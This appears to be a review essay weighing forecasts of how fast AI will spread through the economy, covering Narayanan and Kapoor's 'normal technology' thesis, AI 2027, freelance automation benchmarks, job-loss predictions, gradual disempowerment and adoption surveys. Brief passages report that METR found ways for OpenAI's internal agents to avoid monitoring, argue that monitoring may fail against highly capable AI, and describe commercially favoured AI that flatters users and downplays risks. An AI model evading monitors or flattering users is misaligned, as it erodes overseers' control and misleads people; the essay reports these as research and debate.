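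Innovation is slow where a product has to learn from the real world and mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which a better car could handle harder roads and so collect better data. But that loop took over two decades, because no company could safely put an unproven car on every road at once. In many other trades, much of what an AI would need to learn is known to workers but not written down. Each industry, and sometimes each company, may therefore have to go through the loop separately.

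The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates its warning about safety with a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, sold by the hospital software company Epic. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Hospitals that have seen this happen will want to try a new tool on their own patients before they trust it.

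Diffusion also needs changes that no single user can make. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious. Earlier software has also already sped up the workplaces where AI is introduced, so the steps AI makes faster are often not the ones holding up the work. For example, lawyers who can draft faster may send each other more documents rather than finish sooner.

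A hospital faces all of these limits and a freelance designer hardly any, so the case that change will take decades is much stronger in medicine than in design. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that different industries will change at different speeds, so "decades" is something like an average and may be a poor guide for any particular organisation.

### The electrified factory

Their model case is the electrification of American factories. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how a steam-powered factory had one enormous engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and within about three years electric motors were driving some factory machinery. But in 1899, according to David (1990), motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories,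 and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and Devine (1983) puts its share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

Owners who put in electric motors and changed nothing else gained little. The gains came when they gave up the old layout and arranged their machines in the order of the work, as a production line. To do this, owners had to change their buildings and supervision, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train them differently. Nobody knew the right arrangement in advance, so each industry had to find it by trial and error.

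A technology can spread gradually for decades and then raise productivity quickly. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that for about three decades American manufacturers' output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour they used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth of 1% a year adds up to about 35% over thirty years, while 5% a year adds up to 63% over ten, so manufacturers gained more in the 1920s than in the previous three decades.

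Unlike electricity, software can be delivered to everyone at once over existing wires. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) makes this point about students at an elite American college, 80% of whom had taken up AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. They already owned the devices and paid nothing for the service. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, makes a similar point about the wider economy. Its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

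Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", and that diffusion depends on how long people use a tool and what they use it for. According to Narayanan's slides, when 40% of American adults were using generative AI, it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They are scathing about a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, faster than Facebook or Spotify. Facebook was not much use to people until their friends had joined, and Spotify was open only to invited users at first. Two months is also too short for people to have reorganised their work around a new tool. A year later ChatGPT had only doubled its users, to 200 million.

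Narayanan and Kapoor are right that sign-ups reveal little about diffusion, but it doesn't follow that AI will take the forty years that factories took to adopt electricity. Factory owners spent part of that time putting up new buildings and scrapping steam engines that still worked, whereas an insurance office that wants to reorganise around AI already has its computers. The office still has to work out by trial and error how to change people's jobs, and fast delivery does little to shorten that. The history of electricity therefore gives good reason to expect a lag, but it is weak evidence of how long the lag will last. Narayanan and Kapoor think that instant delivery has made diffusion "slightly faster", but they don't say how they know that the effect is slight.

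Electric motors also couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate, reports the argument that very capable AI might adapt itself to each organisation, solve the problems of its own deployment and learn on the job. If so, AI would help with the kind of redesign that took longest when factories adopted electricity. The review also points out that both camps can explain why AI has had so little visible effect on the whole economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if diffusion is slow, but anyone expecting a surge like that of the 1920s would also expect a period of little effect first.

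### What test scores measure

People who expect sudden change often point to AI's results on exams and other standard tests, which researchers call benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor object that benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what people take them to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which is what language models are best at, and hardly tests how to handle a client or choose a strategy. Tests need questions with clear right answers so that thousands can be marked, and the difficult parts of a profession rarely have such answers.

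People on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans by 2040. But the site defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so the forecast is little help in predicting who will be doing lawyers' work that year.

Test scores also leave out reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gives the example of an AI agent that gets 70% of its tasks right. If it always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, a company can hand over those 70 and keep the other 30. If it fails unpredictably on 3 attempts in 10, someone has to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined could distinguish between these cases. The team therefore measured how consistent agents were, how well they coped with small changes, whether they detected their own failures,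 and how much damage those failures did. Over about two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose steeply, while reliability improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

This is some of the best evidence for the gradual account, because it gives a reason other than timidity for companies to hold back. It also fits Naam's finding that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than test scores suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that the AI community consistently overestimates AI's real-world impact by concentrating on benchmarks. But benchmarks can also lead people to underestimate AI, as there were few signs of this autumn's proofs in scores on mathematics tests.

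### What "normal" means

As a description, "normal technology" means today's AI is a tool and not something like a new species. As a prediction, it means AI's effects will unfold as those of electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the middle outcome they expect, without giving probabilities. As a prescription, it means people should treat AI as a tool they can keep control of, and prepare for many kinds of shocks instead of trying to stop one particular catastrophe.

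Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They are calmer than Kokotajlo about very capable AI because they think people can prevent it from turning capability into power, meaning the ability to change the world around it. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring what it does, and building in switches that stop it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly want these controls, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records.

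Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far outperform people who use AI. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. They replied that people get better at forecasting when they get better data and tools, including AI, and that their claim was never about biology.

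Calling AI "normal" is both a prediction and advice, which makes it difficult to prove wrong. If companies let AI agents run whole departments without supervision in 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored the advice. They do say that human choices could lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project gained a similar excuse when it made its forecasts conditional on nobody slowing AI down. A fairer test is whether the barriers work as Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and they name rapid adoption of AI in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences as a sign to watch for.

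Many readers object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscles, people could still work with their brains, but it isn't clear what they would turn to once machines replaced those too. *AI is not normal technology*, on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about benchmarks and slow diffusion but argues that they understate how far AI could change what it means to be human.

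They have conceded part of this. In their guide they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against. They don't mean that AI is mundane or predictable, and they expect that in the long run it could automate most mental work, as machines have taken over most physical work. People would then specify what they want from AI, supervise it and decide how to use it. This only partly answers the question about brains, because they decline to say what happens if AI becomes better at supervising too. They think that is too far ahead for anyone to plan for.

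Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, rejects the word "normal" for nearly the opposite reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk given to a California State University series in November 2026, she complains that the word makes AI look like the next step in a march of progress that nobody chose. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America and that talk of progress shielded engineers from political scrutiny. She also asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, and their essay a year later, and doubts that AI had started to work as advertised in that time.

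Some of Watters's criticism doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They reject the idea that technology determines its own course as plainly as she does, and their book applied the label "snake oil" only to AI that can't do what its sellers promise. Her view that the technology still doesn't work as advertised is also hard to apply to all AI after this autumn's results in mathematics. But she is right to ask who holds the power. In the essay, market forces and regulators are responsible for much of the work of keeping AI under control, and a worker whose employer brings in an AI system may not feel that society has chosen anything.

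### The argument applied to software engineers

Software engineering is a hard test for the gradual account, since AI is very good at programming, engineers adopted it quickly, and few laws restrict its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe the job as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it when it breaks. They think AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged.

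They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. The arithmetic of bottlenecks gives a similar figure. Narayanan puts coding at perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, output rises by a factor of

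1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With s at one third and k at 8, the factor is about 1.4. Even instant coding would only bring it to 1.5.

However, the formula assumes that the other two-thirds stay as slow as before, which is the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor say that lack of capability isn't what has kept AI out of the outer layers. But one reason they give for having people check the code is that today's AI is too unreliable to go unchecked, which is a limit on capability. If that limit disappears, they rely on their prescription, arguing that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms. Society can do this, but a company under competitive pressure may choose differently.

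OpenAI's figures on its own research also fit the sandwich poorly, because its agents did better at communication and analysis, which look more like the outer layers, than at some kinds of programming. However, carrying out a task is different from being accountable for the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the role of engineers to change. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who does no lifting but controls the crane. Cheaper software could increase demand for engineers, because people who could never have justified paying for a small program will now want one. Narayanan and Kapoor think most office work has the same three layers. That seems plausible for law and medicine, where someone has to sign off on the work, but less so for jobs that are mostly execution.

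### If AI starts to improve itself

In his July keynote to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it, because people conflate four things that don't have to arrive together: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence.

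The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers a wide range of possibilities. At one end, an AI suggests thousands of small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps those that help. Researchers have done this with simpler programs for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas feed into the field. Narayanan expects the near-term version to bring large gains in speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, and much smaller gains in creativity, which nobody knows how to test. Even an AI far better than people at thinking would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

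He also told the audience that language models seemed to be "nowhere close" to the great Eureka moments of science, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came within months. "Nowhere close" has not held up, but his distinction between work a computer can check and work it can't has, since a computer can check proofs. He had called his ideas about creativity hypotheses and asked for measurements, and one of his teams was already working on some. It gave agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers had solved but not yet published. In August Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

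The keynote is least convincing about what happens inside an AI company. Narayanan is probably right that nothing a company does in a laboratory will put everyone out of work, but the danger in *AI 2027* arises before any release, and a company that uses its own AI for research doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer's change of habits. Inside the company, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on technical controls, and they write in their guide that controlling AI without first making its goals match ours doesn't seem particularly hard. This autumn, METR reviewed how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. OpenAI has since extended it, so the gaps may be easy to close, but it isn't safe to assume that all of them are.

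### What both sides agreed, and how it has held up

In their joint statement, published by Asterisk in November 2025, the two author teams agreed on more than the near-term forecasts. None of them thinks anyone has solved misalignment. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give AI control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. They want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that employ people who understand AI. They also agree that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because society learns about its risks by using it.

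Their strongest shared warning is against rapid, secret improvement in AI. They say the public needs to learn of the latest capabilities quickly. METR's report on Anthropic goes only some way towards that, because it lacks its most informative evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen about whether "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) could be built in a laboratory. Both groups use the term to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory isn't enough, because whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on the environment it works in, and it could learn from that environment only as fast as events there unfold. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think a laboratory may well be enough. They also think that controls such as monitoring will fail once AI is well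 beyond human ability, so they consider solving alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it one safeguard among several.

A year is long enough to check some of the shared forecasts.

| What both sides expected | How it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | On course: METR is running short of tasks that the best models fail |
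| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | Open, but reliability has improved slowly |
| Until strong AGI arrives, AI won't work on its own for long periods | Doubtful: OpenAI's agents took 88 hours over the Navier–Stokes problem |
| In early 2029 AI won't be able to discover new science independently | Wrong, more than two years early |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Open |

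One can quibble about the fourth row, since mathematics isn't laboratory science and people contributed to the proofs. But nobody who expected AI to be unable to make discoveries in 2029 would have expected either result in 2026. Both teams made that mistake, so it doesn't settle the argument between them, though events now look more like the story in *AI 2027* than like the cautious forecast its writers signed.

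The missed forecast has little direct bearing on diffusion. In Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme, a proof belongs to the invention stage. It needs no customers, new working habits or changes in the law, and a computer can check it in private. The slow stages could still be as slow as they were a year ago. For example, knowing that the equations of fluid flow can break down doesn't make an aviation authority approve a new aircraft any sooner.

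It matters more indirectly, because AI that can produce such proofs is more likely to do original AI research than it seemed in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor can keep their estimate of how fast hospitals and law firms change, but they should now put a higher probability on their exception for recursive self-improvement. They should also be less sure that there are few mental tasks in which AI can leave people far behind, since research mathematics is beginning to look like one.

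### What a wider panel expects

Both author teams have reputations to defend, so a panel with less at stake is a useful check. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

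The panel's forecast is much later than those of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, whose medians were between 2030 and 2035 when they signed the joint statement. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast 50 years of human advantage in many jobs, which would last until at least 2075. They didn't exclude physical jobs, so their forecast isn't strictly comparable with the panel's. On office work, though, the panel looks closer to *AI 2027* than to Narayanan and Kapoor.

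The panel's dates also have weaknesses. The milestone must be met in every occupation, so a single one that lags would make the date later. The dates also assume that the milestone is reached before 2100, which makes them earlier by leaving out whatever chance the forecasters gave to its not happening by then. And the forecasters answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

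The question was also about capability, so the answers don't show when AI will change the economy. Narayanan is less cautious about that than his reputation suggests. He told his audience in July that today's models could transform the economy even if they never improved, once people overcome the barriers to using them, and that this might take a couple of decades. That would mean a very large economic change by the late 2040s, about when the panel expects AI to outdo most professionals.

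## Sudden job loss and slow loss of control

Two other accounts fit neither *AI 2027* nor *AI as Normal Technology*. Some people expect AI to eliminate a large share of office jobs within a few years but remain under human control. Others fear that people will lose control slowly, through the gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring.

### From junior jobs to the whole economy

In the job-loss account, AI agents first learn office tasks such as drafting contracts and reconciling accounts. Firms then stop hiring juniors, because juniors mostly do these tasks. As the agents improve, firms cut experienced staff too, and their competitors follow to keep costs down. Finally, people who have lost their jobs spend less, so firms that never used AI lose customers and cut jobs as well.

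An AI as good as a competent trainee is enough to start this process, and no part of it requires superintelligence. But firms would have to change how they work much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A hiring freeze is the part that could most easily happen quickly, since a firm doesn't have to dismiss anyone and can start recruiting again the next year.

In May 2025, Amodei made the best-known forecast, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, and told AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" them. He repeated the warning in an essay in January 2026. That July, Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune,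 2026). McCrory's finding doesn't refute the forecast, which runs until 2030.

The American labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was a little over 4% when he spoke. A rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work, and 20% about 27 million. Cuts to entry-level office jobs alone probably couldn't raise unemployment to 20%. The cuts would have to spread to experienced staff, or spending would have to fall a long way.

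Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, made a bigger and vaguer claim at the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer, saying AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States (Fortune, 2025). He gave no date and, TechSpot noted, did not elaborate. His main subject was education, which he thinks steers too many young people towards university and too few towards skilled trades. He also said that technology companies' hiring of entry-level workers had halved since 2019. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so that comparison can't show how much of the fall AI caused. Amodei's forecast is easier to check because it specifies a group, a number and a deadline, though he said only that it "could" happen.

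The fall in spending, which one of the viral essays of February 2026 dramatised, is the least certain step. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy and that about 60% of national output goes to labour, so a collapse in wages would certainly hurt. But the money firms save on wages goes to shareholders, or to customers through lower prices, and they will spend some of it. Governments can also replace lost income. When the pandemic pushed US unemployment to nearly 15% in April 2020, household income rose, because government payments more than made up for the lost pay. Congress might be slower to help if the losses looked permanent and people disagreed about the cause.

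### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence that AI can do the work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent can complete a whole freelance project. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork and dropped work that needed physical labour, contact with the client, a team, or a long wait to see the result. They bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 after several rounds of review.

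The projects include video games, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. Half took a freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and what the freelancer delivered. The agent receives only the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the evaluators agree about 94% of the time. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

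In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, out of about $144,000 for the whole set. Evaluators found that nearly half of all the AI work was of poor quality and more than a third was incomplete. Failures included an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes, and a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and simple interactive charts.

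Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a rate of 15.8%, and Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for the same model in July 2026. Part of that rise came from better software around the models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled roughly every three months for just over a year. It can double only once more before it approaches 100%, but even if it rose much more slowly, models would soon be able to complete most of these projects.

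AI doesn't need to succeed every time to take work away from freelancers. Suppose a client tries an AI first and hires a freelancer only if the AI fails. If the freelancer charges H, the AI succeeds with probability p, and running the AI and checking its work costs c, the client saves money on average whenever

c < p × H.

For the median project, which cost $200, the client could afford to spend $5 on an AI attempt when AI succeeded 2.5% of the time. At a 41.3% success rate, the client can afford about $83. The evaluators needed about 11 minutes to judge each piece of work, so checking is cheap enough to make an AI attempt worthwhile on many projects. A real client would need longer because they would have no finished human version for comparison, and these figures hold only if the client notices every failure.

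### Projects and jobs

The usual objection is that a job involves more than a set of tasks. An employee also notices when instructions are wrong, remembers why a customer hated the last design, and is accountable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about software engineers.

The objection was stronger when researchers tested AI mainly on exam questions and small pieces of work. Completing a freelance project requires planning it, combining many tasks, checking the result and delivering it in a usable form. AI now does all of this in about two out of five projects, so the reply to the objection no longer depends on extrapolating from separate tasks to finished work.

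However, the projects leave out some of the hardest parts of office work. Each brief came from the freelancer who had already done the job, so it contained everything an agent needed. In an office, someone first has to turn a vague request into such a brief. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI scoring 100% might still be worse than people at the teamwork and client work they excluded. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary employment, in which Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the model that scored 41.3% on freelance projects, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

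Firms could also have given this kind of project to freelancers for the past twenty years, yet they still employ people, which suggests that employees provide something a well-briefed outsider doesn't. But freelancers aren't much cheaper than employees, and AI may be, so firms may now accept more inconvenience to use it.

Juniors are more exposed to AI than their managers, because a junior often works from a brief that someone else wrote, and someone else will check the work. The Remote Labor Index is therefore much better evidence for the forecast that junior hiring will fall than for the forecast that cuts will spread to everyone else.

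After earlier waves of automation, people moved into new jobs. Mazeika and colleagues doubt that this will keep working if AI takes many existing jobs. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they took next, whereas an AI general enough to do all of today's remote work probably could. This argument is convincing for an AI that scores close to 100% on a wide range of work. At a score of 41%, AI still leaves other jobs for people to move into, though they may not have long to make the move.

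Firms also hire juniors because they will need senior staff later. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations can take immediate savings from AI while letting the human skills they still depend on decline. Its example is software development, where people still need to check and maintain AI's output. One firm can avoid the cost of training juniors by hiring people its competitors trained, but that stops working if every firm does it.

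### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and his co-authors make a similar argument about whole societies. They think that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator depends on guards who can refuse to shoot.

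Each time an institution replaces workers with AI, it needs people a little less. The replacement can be sensible, because the AI is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes. But once AI does most of the work, strikes lose their force, and a government can ignore its citizens with few consequences.

Solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. If people lose their wages, a government can tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. That would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable but lose their say over what happens. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Good wages in the early years would be little reassurance. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has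 taken over the last.

Some historical evidence supports the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to listen less to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Pensioners also do well in many rich democracies, partly because they vote, although few of them work. Votes and laws can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while others still work, but nobody knows whether that protection would last if hardly anyone did.

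The argument also depends on competition being strong enough to push people out of decisions as well as tasks. This is plausible in online advertising, where faster decisions make more money and most mistakes cost little. It is less plausible in surgery or aviation, where one bad mistake can ruin a company and regulators can insist on human approval. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another pressure, arguing that an institution that compares human deliberation with the speed of a machine will see the person as an expensive delay and remove them. People who no longer make decisions then lose the ability to make them, which seems to justify handing over more decisions.

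Jedlička doubts that people would let all this happen. He objects that the gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. AI now threatens the jobs of many skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different approaches, which makes a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

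This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the British government that suppressed it still relied on human soldiers. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it early. Resistance is most likely to work while governments and employers still need the people resisting.

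### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In the gradual disempowerment account, institutions may run very well but no longer for people's benefit. Kasirzadeh contrasts an abrupt, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until a shock breaks them.

A decisive catastrophe starts with a single superintelligent system whose influence reaches almost everything and keeps growing. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many ordinary systems that each damage some part of society, such as finance or the news, and the damage in one part makes other parts more fragile.

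Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Mass job loss is one of several stresses in this story, and it makes all the others harder to survive.

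One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but societies recovered from it, which counts against her argument. She doesn't say how much damage would amount to a critical threshold, so nobody can use her hypothesis to tell how close the world is to one.

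Her distinction is more useful for deciding who should monitor the risks. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she would have international bodies monitor the most advanced AI. To prevent an accumulative one, she wants regulators in many sectors to track harms and share what they find, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system. Inspecting a few AI laboratories would miss most of the systems in her accumulative scenario.

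### Who would lose control

The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that some people would keep their power. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their wages and political influence, but argues that people would still own the companies, land and computers, so the income from AI would go to them. They could have AI invest it, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. Presidents and the heads of AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The essay concludes that, unless AI is misaligned, extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power.

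One reply is that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry or a company might likewise stop taking much notice of the person nominally in charge. The comparison is flawed, however, because English kings lost their powers partly through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

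The objection succeeds against the claim that all of humanity would probably lose control even if AI did what its owners wanted. But for most people, a world in which a few hundred owners control everything would be nearly as bad as one in which nobody does.

The essay is less dismissive of a case where AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People might prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and companies would compete to sell such systems. The few who wanted the truth would then have trouble persuading everyone else. This seems the most plausible version of the account, because it requires only ordinary commercial incentives and AI that is a little less honest than it should be.

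The essay also argues that people will understand a slow problem better as it develops and can respond then, but this assumes they will still be able to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people don't have to supervise everything AI does, but they need practical ways to challenge its decisions and change how institutions use it. Delegation becomes an existential danger, on this account, only if people permanently lose those ways.

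### What follows for organisations

In *AI 2027*, one AI company and the government that oversees it make the most important decisions. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that harm comes from ordinary decisions to adopt AI in thousands of organisations, even where the AI works as the seller promised.

An insurer might start by having AI draft decisions on claims for its staff to approve. When they approve 98 out of 100 drafts, it asks them to check only a sample. It doesn't replace experienced staff who retire, and later it lets AI handle appeals too. Each step saves money and may make the decisions fairer. After ten years, customers can't dispute a decision with a person, and the insurer no longer employs anyone who could do the work without AI.

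Adopting AI slowly doesn't prevent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor value slow adoption because it gives people time to notice problems and adapt, but it also gives staff time to forget how to do the work. A hospital that takes twenty years to hand diagnosis over to AI can end up as dependent on it as one that takes five, unless it uses the extra time to keep its doctors in practice.

An organisation can at least check whether its own decisions are still reversible. It can have staff handle some cases without AI and give a person the authority to overturn the AI's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These measures are useful even to a manager who thinks human disempowerment is far-fetched, because an insurer, for example, still needs to process claims during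 an outage.

A single insurer can do little about the larger danger, because if it keeps expensive staff it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Rules for the whole industry would achieve more. But they would have to come from a government that still answers to its citizens, and Kulveit and his co-authors fear that governments will be replacing people with AI at the same time.

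## How fast organisations are taking up AI

Estimates of how many organisations use AI depend on who is asked. Late in 2025, 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while 41% of workers told a group of economists that they used it for their jobs. Senior executives' answers to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the workforce was at a firm that used it. People who expect slow change and people who expect upheaval can therefore both quote a real survey figure that seems to support their view.

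### Who answers, and to what question

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, sets the three surveys side by side.

| Survey | Who answers | Question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | About 20,000 businesses at a time | Did this business use AI "in any of its business functions"? | The last two weeks | 18% of firms, December 2025 |
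| Real-Time Population Survey (academic economists) | About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | No fixed period, with follow-ups about the last week | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | 1,032 senior executives | Which of seven kinds of AI does your firm use? | Asked once, in November 2025 | 78%, weighted by employees |

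The Census Bureau sends its survey to 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that take turns, so each firm receives it every 12 weeks. Only about one firm in ten replies. The mix of firms is close to that of the whole country, where 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, so the 18% mostly describes very small businesses. One person answers for each firm, and about 10% of respondents tick "do not know".

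The survey of individuals covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or video on request. It counts a worker who uses ChatGPT to shorten an email, even if their boss doesn't know. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain that they recruit respondents online from a commercial panel. The respondents' answers about earnings, industry and working from home match official statistics. Their use of ChatGPT also matches the results of a survey that picked households by address and included people without internet access, which suggests that the panel is not unusually keen on technology.

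The executives chose from a list that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning as well as chatbots, so a warehouse with robot arms but no chatbot counts as using AI. Counting only large language models lowers the 78% to 54%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the same economists' survey across four countries, in which 69% of firms used AI.

All of these surveys probably miss some AI use. Goldschlag (2026) points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that people may not know about AI built into other software. For example, an accountant whose program flags odd payments may not know that it uses machine learning to find them.

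### Counting firms and counting employees

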